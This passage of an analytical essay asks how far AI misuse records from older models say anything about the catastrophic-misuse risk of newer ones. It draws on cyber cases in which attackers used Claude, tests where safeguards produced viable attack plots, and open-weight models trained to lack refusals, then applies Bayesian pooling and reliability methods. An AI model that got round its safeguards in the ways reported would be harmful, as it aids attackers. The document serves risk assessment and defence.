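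Official forecasters who looked beyond the record did somewhat better. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC expected attacks to become more frequent and more damaging within two years, mainly through improvements to existing methods. That was a good description of what followed. But it also expected AI to give even the most capable states only minimal help with moving from one computer to others inside a network. By September 2025, the Chinese espionage group was using Claude to do much of that work.

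A second forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would remain involved. Taken literally, this has held up, since people still chose the targets in the cases Anthropic described. But only four months later, Anthropic detected a mostly automated campaign. The NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely", which nobody could have concluded from the misuse record alone.

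### More misuse or better detection

Part of the apparent change could come from companies looking harder for misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the six months from March 2025 to 56 per cent in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

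Better detection could plausibly have raised the riskier accounts' share of those Anthropic found from 33 to 56 per cent, even if misuse had not changed. Suppose that attackers held 400 riskier and 400 less risky accounts in each half-year, and that Anthropic always caught half of the less risky ones. If it caught a quarter of the riskier accounts in the first half-year, they would make up 100 of the 300 it found, or 33 per cent. If it caught 64 per cent of them in the next, they would make up 256 of 456, or 56 per cent.

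Counts of the most serious cases are also less conclusive than they look. Anthropic places three operations in its September 2026 report at the most autonomous end of its scale. With the 2025 espionage campaign, that makes four in the 20 months from January 2025 to August 2026, and companies reported none in the 24 months before. If such operations happened at a constant rate, the chance that all four would fall in the later period is

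$$\left(\frac{20}{44}\right)^4 \approx 4\%.$$

If attackers used AI twice as much per month in the later period, the chance rises to about 15 per cent ($(40/64)^4$). Similar operations before March 2025 could also have gone unreported, because Anthropic lists no threat reports from before that month.

The best evidence that AI's role in attacks has changed comes from sources that don't depend on how many accounts a company catches. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4 gave attackers little help, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have been running whole campaigns undetected in 2023. Later models did much better on tests, including simulated attacks on whole networks. Google recognised the criminals' exploit from its code, not from conversations on its own service. The change in AI's role is therefore well supported, but growth in the number of such attacks is not.

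### From frequent attacks to rare ones

In cybersecurity, newer models did things for attackers that the record of older ones gave no reason to expect. This is evidence against assuming that a misuse record will stay the same from one generation to the next. It is weaker evidence that the record for mass-casualty attacks will also change. A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself because the attack takes place entirely on computers, whereas a biological attack has physical stages. AI also made cyberattacks cheaper and faster, but none of the reported ones killed large numbers of people, so they are not evidence of whether the worst possible harm rises steeply with capability.

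There are also far more cyberattackers than bioterrorists. Many of them try every new tool, so a new ability can show up in the misuse record within months. Because very few people attempt mass murder with a pathogen, a model could make such an attack easier for years before anyone used it for one.

The cyber record did contain warnings, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect. In June 2025, Anthropic identified the extortion case, in which a person still directed the operation. It detected the much more autonomous espionage campaign in mid-September, so defenders who understood the first case had about three months before the second. With a rare kind of attack, a milder warning case may never happen, or may go unnoticed because the plotter gave up.

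## Which parts of the record carry over

An analyst who either pools an old record with a new one or throws it away is treating the record as a single piece of evidence. It holds evidence about several things, and a new model generation changes only some of them. To separate them, the analyst can write the expected harm per year as a product:

$$H = N \times i \times a \times f \times s \times d$$

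Here $N$ is the number of people with access to the model, $i$ is the share of them who intend serious harm, and $a$ is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. For each attempt, $f$ is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it, $s$ is the chance that it then succeeds with the model's help, and $d$ is the average damage if it succeeds. Anterola and colleagues multiply just three factors (attempts, chance of success and harm per success) and note that AI could raise any of them.

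Each factor applies only to the people who remain after the earlier factors. So $s$ is the chance of success for people who want to attack, try to, and get past the safeguards. These people may be much less skilled than the average user. The formula also leaves out any harm from people the safeguards stop, although some of them would carry on without a model.

A record with little misuse shows only that the product of all the factors has been small. Any one factor close to zero would make it small, so each factor needs its own evidence.

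### Access, intent and attempts

Access is the easiest factor to measure, because companies publish user figures. It depends on how a developer releases a model, so it can differ greatly even between two models of the same generation.

Intent probably changes little when a new model comes out, since few people would start wanting to commit mass murder because of a better chatbot. The evidence about intent also long predates AI, since police and courts have decades of records on who attempted mass murder and why. But intent can change for other reasons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. An old estimate of intent could therefore still be right when a new model comes out but wrong in a more violent decade. Governments have also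 misjudged intent badly. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, recounts that senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat from al-Qaeda.

Attempts are more likely than intent to change from one model to the next, because people may wait for a method they expect to work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that terrorists favour cheap, reliable and adaptable technology. A model that makes up passwords, as Claude did during the 2025 espionage campaign, is not reliable. Even if few people attempted an attack with such a model, more might try with one known for accuracy.

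*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. They said the group began using AI years ago, and Juelich reports that it has since made AI part of its combat and daily operations.

### Safeguards, success and damage

Testers can measure how often safeguards fail without waiting for an attacker. *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (Deutscher Präventionstag, 2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent almost 2,500 single prompts to 27 leading models, and that about a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini had all produced "viable" attack plots for its investigators despite the models' safeguards (ABC News, *AI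 models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). Both tests judged what the models wrote, and nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the results provide evidence about $f$ but not about $s$.

Tricks that got past an older model's safeguards are a useful guide to what attackers will try next, since they may also work on newer models. The rate at which the old safeguards failed is less useful, because developers change safeguards when they change models. They usually do so to strengthen them, but SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra answered requests that its predecessor had refused.

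The chance of success depends most directly on capability, so the record of older models is the poorest guide to it. The record is a middling guide to damage, which depends largely on targets, medicine and emergency services. A model's release doesn't immediately change these, but a more capable model might help an attacker choose a deadlier method. There has been no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, so analysts have to base damage estimates on attacks without AI, which vary enormously. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five.

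### More capability, with old and new safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. The old model and both new ones have the same users, but the new models are 20 times as likely as the old one to make an attempt at misuse succeed. One new model keeps the old safeguards, and the other has much stronger ones.

| Factor | Old model | New model, same safeguards | New model, stronger safeguards |
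|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 500 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| Share who intend serious harm | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that they try in a year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **2** | **40** | **1** |

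For the new model with the same safeguards, the analyst can keep five of the six old estimates, but the change in the sixth makes expected deaths 20 times as high. The old record would have given almost no sign of this. The old model would lead to one successful attack every 500 years on average, so three years without one were 99.4 per cent likely. If the old model had been as helpful as the new one, it would have led to one every 25 years on average, and three years without one would still have been 89 per cent likely.

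Keeping the other five estimates unchanged may also understate the risk. If word spread that the new model was useful and the chance of trying rose from 2 to 6 per cent, expected deaths would rise to 120 a year.

In the last column, the safeguards fail one fortieth as often, which more than offsets the greater capability, so expected deaths fall to half the old figure. A failure rate of 1 per cent would keep expected deaths at the old figure. But the reduction depends on the safeguards holding all year. Suppose someone publishes a way round them, and they fail 20 per cent of the time for the month the developer takes to fix it. Expected deaths for the year then come to about 4, twice as many as with the old model, even if attackers don't rush to exploit the gap.

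### Why harm is better evidence than its absence

Suppose a more capable model helps any given attacker at least as much as the old one did, so that $s_{\text{new}} \geq s_{\text{old}}$, and that safeguards, access and defences stay the same. If attackers succeeded at least 1 per cent of the time with the old model, they will succeed at least that often with the new one. An analyst can therefore use a record of harm to set a minimum success rate for the new model. A record without harm doesn't set a maximum, because attackers who succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time with the old model could succeed more often with the new one.

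The minimum holds only until defenders adapt. If criminals used the old model to exploit a software flaw that the software's maker has since fixed, the same attack will fail with the new model. The case remains a warning about the kind of attack and the people who attempt it, more than about the particular method.

What a model contributed also matters. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The attack killed far fewer people than the catastrophes at issue here would, but it is evidence that people with lethal intent use these models and that safeguards didn't stop this group from using one. An analyst can carry that evidence over to a newer model with similar safeguards.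 The case is much weaker evidence of uplift, because people built bombs long before chatbots existed and the group might have managed without one.

### Restricted access

Suppose 10,000 vetted professionals use a new model for a year and nobody misuses it. If one person in a million intends serious harm, as in the example above, a group that size would contain 0.01 would-be attackers on average, compared with 500 among 500 million members of the public. Vetting should make the first number even smaller. The year would therefore almost certainly have passed without serious misuse, however dangerous the model was.

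Anterola and colleagues adjust for access with a multiplier, using illustrative values they chose themselves. They set it to 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights. An analyst could divide observed harm by this multiplier to estimate harm under general release. For example, two incidents a year under restricted access with a multiplier of 0.1 would suggest about 20 a year under general release. But zero incidents would still give an estimate of zero, so the multiplier can't turn a restricted release without incidents into useful evidence about a general one. Harm under restricted access is a particularly serious warning because it occurred with so few potential attackers.

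### Open weights and changes after release

The record of a monitored service reflects the company's filters and bans as well as the model. The filters and bans don't come with a downloaded open-weight model, and people can train away its refusals. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper (2025) reports finding about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had trained specifically to lack safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, open models without safety controls complied with almost every request. For such models, $f$ in the formula is close to 1, and a low failure rate on a monitored service can't be used to estimate it.

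Casper also put open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, strong safeguards on a closed model keep a given ability from attackers for only a few months.

No company can report on the misuse of downloaded models, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls on security and biosecurity agencies to set up teams that track it, including exploit code written by AI, and to share intelligence across borders. These models still provide unusually useful evidence, because if one without safeguards has been freely available for years and no mass-casualty attack has followed, safeguards can't explain the absence of an attack. That is some reassurance about closed models of similar capability, which are harder to misuse.

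The conditions can also change after release without any change by the developer. Someone may build software that lets an old model do more, as the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case did with Claude. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change what an open-weight model knows and what it refuses. Developers can make harmful fine-tuning harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper estimates that this makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

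### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper, one of its authors, explained the thinking behind it to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. Casper expects a very large attack to be cyber, biological or chemical, and to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

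That last expectation is mostly about $f$. If it is right, the first attack will come through a model that is capable enough and badly protected, but not necessarily the most capable one available. A clean record for well-protected models would then be little help in judging how close such an attack is.

The expectation is hard to test after an attack, because people would then say that any closed model involved had poor safeguards, so someone has to rate the safeguards beforehand. Tech Against Terrorism's tests could do this, since they grade models as pass or fail. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An attack through a model that had passed would count against Casper and suggest that good safeguard test results deserve less trust.

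### The view that the limits lie outside the model

The four-premise argument matters most if the limit on harm is how much a model can help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing the setting in which people use it.

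Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email is ordinary, and the harm lies in the link or file, which the model isn't given. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. They see the same pattern in biology. They argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology.

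Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want analysts to assess marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to that from existing models and other technology. But they accept that AI could help somewhat with the physical work, and they want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models.

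Their view would make old records more informative. Suppose that the chance of success is $s = k \times m$, where $k$ is the chance that an attacker gets the necessary knowledge and $m$ the chance that they then obtain the materials, do the physical work and carry out the attack. If a new model can change only $k$, which can't exceed 1, then

$$s_{\text{new}} \leq \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{k_{\text{old}}}.$$

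If attackers using the old model and the internet already got the knowledge they needed half the time, even a perfect adviser could at most double their chance of success. A record of no harm from the old model would then help set an upper limit on the new model's risk of misuse.

Scarce intent also limits the number of successful attacks, since they can't outnumber attempts. If only one person tries to start an epidemic in 50 years, a model that guaranteed success would lead to one deliberate epidemic in that time. The damage could still be enormous, but no model could make such attacks frequent unless it also led more people to try.

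Slow adoption limits how fast misuse changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US policy institute CSIS, observes that most terrorist groups innovate little and that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. It expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, the next few years should look much like the last few. Boko Haram's early use of AI fits this better than it first seems to, because the group applied AI to a war it was already fighting.

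### Replies to this view

The maximum that follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds only if models leave $m$ unchanged. A model that can find suppliers, order equipment and explain why an experiment failed would raise $m$ too, although a lack of hands-on skill might still hold people back. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that AI-assisted planning will lower barriers further as agents link the stages of an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this was an open question. They criticised OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 for testing a few hours of searching for information rather than whether AI could help people get a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

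The rarity of harmful intent may also protect us less than it seems to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that very few people are both able and willing to make a biological weapon, and that AI could give the ability to more of those who are willing. Suppose that 100,000 people have the skill, that another 20 million could manage with a good enough model, and that one person in a million in each group wants to use it. Without the model, the expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.1, so there is probably nobody. With it, the number is about 20. The share of people with harmful intent is the same in both cases, but an analyst who had studied only the skilled group would have concluded that intent was too rare to matter.

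Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Anyone who concludes from few past incidents that few people would ever attempt misuse risks making this error.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Their assessment covered the models and defences of the time. In May 2026, Google attributed an exploit to AI. This doesn't refute their assessment, because nobody has identified the model, but it does show why such assessments should be repeated for each generation of models.

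Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket claim that safety is not a property of the model. Some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and deciding which takes judgement. If safety depends on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a misuse record from vetted users or a monitored service is weak evidence about an open release, even of the same model. Their view makes old records more useful for comparing generations of models but less useful for comparing kinds of release.

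### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views lead to different expectations about things that researchers and police can observe before any catastrophe.

| Observation | If outside factors are the limit | If the model's help is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where failed plots break down | At materials, equipment or resolve, whichever model the plotters used | At steps that newer models can solve, so later plots get further |
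| Who the plotters are | Mostly people with relevant training | More and more people without it |
| Attempts after a model becomes known as useful | About as many as before | More than before |
| Trials in which people must also obtain legal materials themselves | Newer models barely improve success | Newer models clearly improve it |

In cybersecurity, where attackers need few physical materials, the evidence already suggests that how much a model could help was an important limit on what attackers could do. Attackers did much more with the models of 2025 and 2026 than with earlier ones, and some of these attackers had little training.

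The question is still open for biological attacks. Active Site gave its participants a laboratory and materials, so its trial can't show whether AI helps people get them. Capable open-weight models will be a further test. If such a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work and several years passed without a rise in serious attempts, the likelier explanation would be that few people have the intent or the materials.

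Failed plots are the most promising source of evidence, because they can accumulate even if no plot succeeds. But an investigator has to establish which model the plotters used, what output it gave them and where they got stuck. The police may withhold these details, as they have in the Montreal school case.

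## How much weight an old record deserves

Suppose people used a series of older models for 100 months without a serious AI-enabled attack, and have now used a more capable model for 3 months, also without one. The upper limit an analyst can put on the new model's attack rate depends almost entirely on how much weight they give the 100 months with older models.

If attacks happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a month, the chance of seeing none in $T$ months is $e^{-\lambda T}$. With 95 per cent confidence, the analyst can reject any rate so high that this chance would be below 5 per cent. Solving $e^{-\lambda T}=0.05$ gives the limit:

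$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

The analyst includes the old months by choosing a discount weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how much one month with the old models counts towards a claim about the new one. The effective number of months is then $T=3+100w$.

| Weight on old months | Effective months | Upper limit if the new model's 3 months are quiet | Upper limit if they include one attack |
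|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | 103 | 0.03 a month | 0.05 a month |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0.23 a month | 0.36 a month |
| 0 (no pooling) | 3 | 1 a month | 1.6 a month |

With full pooling, the analyst can rule out attack rates above about one every three years, but without pooling, only rates above one a month. Hardly anyone expects monthly attacks, so the limit of 1 a month reflects how little three months of data can exclude rather than what the analyst believes.

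The last column shows the danger of full pooling. An analyst who has just seen an attack within three months would still put the rate at no more than one every 22 months, because the old months make up 97 per cent of the total. (The limit in that column is about $4.74/T$, because one attack has happened.)

Even full pooling supports only a modest claim. By the same formula, about 1,000 quiet years would be needed to lower the limit to 0.3 per cent a year, the median expert estimate of epidemic risk in the survey by Williams and colleagues.

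### Full pooling and proven-in-use arguments

Engineers sometimes count old experience in full. When they reuse a component that has worked for years in another product, they may cite its service history in what they call a proven-in-use argument. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the conditions for this from a mathematical model in which faults are in the software from the start and outside events trigger them at random. The statistical pattern of the triggering must stay the same over time, the old and new components and their surroundings must be similar, and someone must have recorded every failure and all the time in use. If engineers fix a bug, they usually have to treat the corrected version as a different component.

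A new model generation changes far more than a bug fix does, so an analyst can't defend full pooling by this standard. Two accidents that Schäbe and Braband discuss show why engineers are so strict.

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. On rough assumptions, Schäbe and Braband estimate that it ran for 50,000 flawless hours before the first incident. An international standard requires 300,000 for even its lowest safety level. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the risk rose as they became better at using the machine.

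The second accident involved the guidance platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which Schäbe and Braband assume worked without error in all 116 flights. Engineers reused the platform in Ariane 5 and tested it less because of that history. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, which crashed both the primary and the back-up computer, and its first flight failed in June 1996. In this case, only the component's surroundings had changed.

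Misuse records also don't meet the requirement to record every failure. If companies and police would notice only 30 per cent of serious attempts, 103 months without a known attempt count as about 31, and the upper limit on the rate of attempts rises from 0.03 to 0.10 a month. Missing details can matter too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A count of banned accounts that omits what each person was trying to do has a similar gap.

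### A fixed discount weight

No pooling avoids these errors, but it also throws away what the old record can tell about things that a new release barely changes, such as how many people intend serious harm. Medical statisticians have a method between the two extremes, the power prior. They raise the likelihood of the old data to the power $w$ before combining it with the new data:

$$\pi(\lambda\mid \text{old data})\propto L(\text{old data}\mid\lambda)^{w}\,\pi_0(\lambda),$$

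where $\pi_0$ describes what they believed before seeing any data. For 100 quiet months the likelihood is $e^{-100\lambda}$. Raised to the power 0.1, it becomes $e^{-10\lambda}$, which is the likelihood of 10 quiet months. This is where the effective months in the table come from. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* limits the weight to at most 1 because it generally makes no sense to count old data for more than new data.

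*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* combines two drug-treatment studies in this way and gives two reasons for a weight below 1: the old and new samples may differ, and a very large old data set could overwhelm a small new one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises the second problem in its draft guidance on drug trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). If researchers gave data from adults full weight in a trial with children, the adult data would often determine the trial's result, no matter how the children responded.

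Drug companies already borrow data from past trials. The maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, included results from an earlier trial in the analysis of its final one, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. But both trials tested the same product. A closer parallel to a new AI model would be a trial of a stronger drug that borrowed data from a trial of a weaker one.

Choosing a weight takes judgement, so the FDA wants companies to justify how much they borrow from earlier data and to set the method before the trial. Misuse analysts could likewise publish their weight for the old record before a new model's first months of use, so that they can't later pick whichever weight gives the answer they want.

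An analyst could also work backwards from a claim. To claim no more than one attack every 20 months, the analyst needs 60 effective months, which means giving each month with the old models a weight of 0.57. Critics can then ask whether a month with the old models tells us more than half as much as a month with the new one.

### Estimating how much generations differ

With a hierarchical model, the analyst estimates how much generations differ instead of choosing a weight. The model assumes that each generation has its own attack rate and that the rates come from a common distribution with spread $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, all generations have the same rate and the analyst pools their data fully. If $\tau$ is very large, the old rates provide almost no information about the new one.

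For estimates with normally distributed errors, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, point out that every fixed spread corresponds exactly to a fixed discount weight. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of the old estimate, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}.$$

The weight therefore falls as the old record grows and $\sigma$ shrinks. Suppose an old generation's record contains 400 fraud cases, so that the logarithm of its fraud rate has a standard error of about 0.05. Suppose also that the logarithm of a generation's rate typically differs from the average by 0.3, which means the rate is about a third higher or a quarter lower. The weight is then 0.014, and the 400 old cases are worth about as much as 5.5 cases from the new model. With 4,000 old cases the figure would still be about 5.5, because more data about the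 old generation can't reduce the uncertainty about how far the new one differs from it.

Hierarchical models also require exchangeability, which roughly means that there is no reason to expect one generation's rate to be higher than another's. In its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010), the FDA advises that clinicians should not be able to predict whether the new trial's results will be higher or lower than those of earlier trials. It accepts that results from earlier generations of a device can sometimes predict how a new one will perform if the changes are minor. Medical devices suit this kind of prediction because they usually act physically and on one part of the body.

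People expect a more capable AI model to be more useful to attackers, so they can predict the direction of at least one difference from older models. The FDA allows statisticians to adjust for predictable differences and then treat what remains as exchangeable. Making that adjustment for catastrophic misuse would require knowing how fast harm rises with capability, which is the main thing in dispute.

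### Why zeros cannot reveal the right weight

It may seem that enough generations with quiet records would eventually show how similar they are. Imagine five generations, each in use for 20 months, with attack rates of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 a month. The last is 100 times as dangerous as the first. The chance that all five records are quiet depends only on the sum of the rates, which is 0.0144:

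$$e^{-20\times 0.0144}\approx 75\%.$$

Five identical generations, each with a rate of 0.00288 a month, would also have rates adding up to 0.0144, so the chance of five quiet records would again be 75 per cent. Nobody could use the records to tell the two histories apart, yet they imply very different risks for a sixth generation. If the rates went on roughly tripling, the sixth would have a rate of 0.03 a month and a 45 per cent chance of at least one attack in 20 months, compared with about 6 per cent if all generations were identical.

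Zeros can also make generations look more alike than they are. The observed rate is zero in all five generations, so an analyst who measures the spread by comparing observed rates will find none.

Data from only two sources can't settle the weight, however plentiful they are. Pawel and colleagues took two trials comparing the same pair of antibiotics, which gave almost identical risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17. They began by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5, and the close agreement hardly changed this. Perfectly matching trials of unlimited size would have raised the average only to 0.6. They explain that the number of data sets matters here rather than their size, because two data sets are too few to estimate precisely how much data sets vary.

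Disagreement is more informative, because a large enough conflict between the two results can reduce the weight to zero. But the weight falls slowly as the conflict grows. When the results are three standard errors apart, the most likely weight is still about 0.1, and it fits the data only slightly better than nearby weights.

The same calculation gives a similar result for quiet months. If every weight is equally likely at first, and the analyst has no prior preference among attack rates, three quiet months with the new model make the probability of each weight proportional to

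$$\frac{100w}{100w+3}.$$

The average weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Even endless quiet months with the new model would raise it only to 0.67.

*ANPP* (2024) notes that statisticians have developed many methods that instead set the weight by how well the old and new data agree. One of these, empirical Bayes, picks the weight that makes the new data most likely. Pawel and colleagues suggest it as a practical option because it allows full pooling. Here, though, the fraction above is largest when $w=1$, so after three quiet months the analyst would count all 100 old months in full. But a new model with a rate of 0.1 a month, more than three times the limit from full pooling, would also produce three quiet months 74 per cent of the time.

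The FDA says that methods of this kind protect against conflicts between old and new data because they borrow less from the old data when the two disagree. This works only if the disagreement shows up, and three months is too short for that when the event is rare.

The FDA also describes mixture priors, in which the analyst states a probability that the old data apply at all. Suppose an analyst gives a 50 per cent probability that the old record applies to the new model. If it doesn't, the analyst expects one attack a month on average, with an exponential distribution of possible rates. Three months without an attack would raise the probability that the old record applies to 80 per cent. If the analyst's alternative had instead been one attack every ten months on average, the probability would rise only to 56 per cent. Months without an attack are evidence against high attack rates, so they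 support the old record only to the extent that the alternative was a high rate.

We therefore have to rely on evidence other than the zeros, such as trials that compare how much each generation of models helps people, tests of safeguards, and data on types of misuse that are common enough to count.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers face a related problem when they replace a safety system, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, with one they believe to be better. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what engineers can safely claim about the replacement from the old system's record. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete probability distribution. The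 method then finds the worst result among all the distributions that fit those beliefs.

In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability $p$, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. The assessor also has a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse, meaning that its failure probability is at most $p$. The new system's expected failure probability is then

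$$E = c\,E[\text{failure}\mid\text{no worse}]+(1-c)\,E[\text{failure}\mid\text{worse}].$$

If the new system is no worse, it fails with probability at most $p$. If it is worse, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so it might fail every time. The worst case is therefore

$$E\le cp+(1-c)\times 1 = 1-(1-p)c.$$

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Limit when the old system fails once in 10,000 times | Limit when it fails once in a million times |
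|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1001 | 0.1000 |

With $p=0.0001$, one percentage point of doubt makes the limit about 100 times as high. The last column shows that an old record 100 times as good barely lowers the limit unless the assessor is certain, because with any real doubt the limit is close to $1-c$.

A limit of 1 per cent may seem absurdly cautious for a system that is probably excellent, and Littlewood and colleagues accept that such results can be too conservative to use. One of two ways to improve them is to defend a ceiling $m$ on the failure probability even of a worse system, which then replaces the 1 in the formula. With $c=0.9$, $p=0.0001$ and a ceiling of 0.01, the limit falls from 0.1 to about 0.001.

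The other way is to test the new system. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 times, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 0.11. Ten tests without a failure lower this limit to 0.005, and 1,000 lower it to 0.00104. A few direct tests lower the limit much more than further years of the old system's record could, because they quickly rule out a system that fails most of the time. In this example, however, no number of successful tests would bring the limit below 0.001, the maximum failure rate the assessor claimed for the old system.

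### Why the old system's record makes an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new system even when certain that it is no worse than the old one. This happens when the assessor applies their beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one and then updates them with the new system's tests, an approach that seems cautious.

For example, an assessor might think there is a 50 per cent chance that the old system is perfect and a 50 per cent chance that it fails one time in ten. If the assessor applies the same beliefs to the new system and it then passes 100 tests, they will be almost certain that it is perfect, because a system that fails one time in ten would pass them all only about 3 times in 100,000. The new system's expected failure probability would be about 0.000003.

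Suppose the new system is perfect if the old one is, but fails one time in 100 if the old one fails one time in ten. The new system is then never worse than the old one, and may be much better. But a system that fails one time in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, so after the tests there is still a 27 per cent chance that the new system is imperfect. Its expected failure probability is about 0.0027, roughly 1,000 times the first figure.

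The improvement made a bad system good enough to pass the tests but not to be safe. The assessor, using the old beliefs, assumed that an imperfect new system would be bad enough to fail the tests. The error is smaller when the beliefs are less extreme. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case figure is about three times what the old system's distribution would give.

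Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue more generally, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, that no prior is conservative in itself. Whether it is conservative depends on the claim, the statistical model and the observations. Someone who starts from the old models' attack rate, adds a few quiet months and calls the result a cautious estimate for a new model may be making the mistake that Littlewood and colleagues describe, and doing so without being certain that the new model is no worse than the old ones.

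### Confidence that a new model is no worse

For misuse, $p$ could be the chance that an attacker's attempt succeeds with the old model, and $c$ the confidence that this chance is no higher with the new one. A more capable model should be more useful to anyone who gets its help, so that confidence has to come from safeguards that have improved at least as much as the model's usefulness to attackers.

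Suppose an analyst's best guess is that the new model makes an unblocked attempt 5 times as likely to succeed, but its safeguards let through a tenth as many attempts. These guesses make the new model twice as safe as the old one. Suppose also that the analyst expects each guess to be within a factor of about three of the true value only two times in three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the confidence $c$ is only 66 per cent, and the worst-case limit is at least 34 per cent. For $c$ to reach 99 per cent with the same uncertainty, the analyst's best guess would have to be that the new model is about 44 times as safe.

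If tests were accurate enough to put each guess within 25 per cent of the true value two times in three, the same best guesses would give about 99 per cent confidence. Measuring the two changes more precisely can therefore strengthen a safety claim more than another year of the old model's record.

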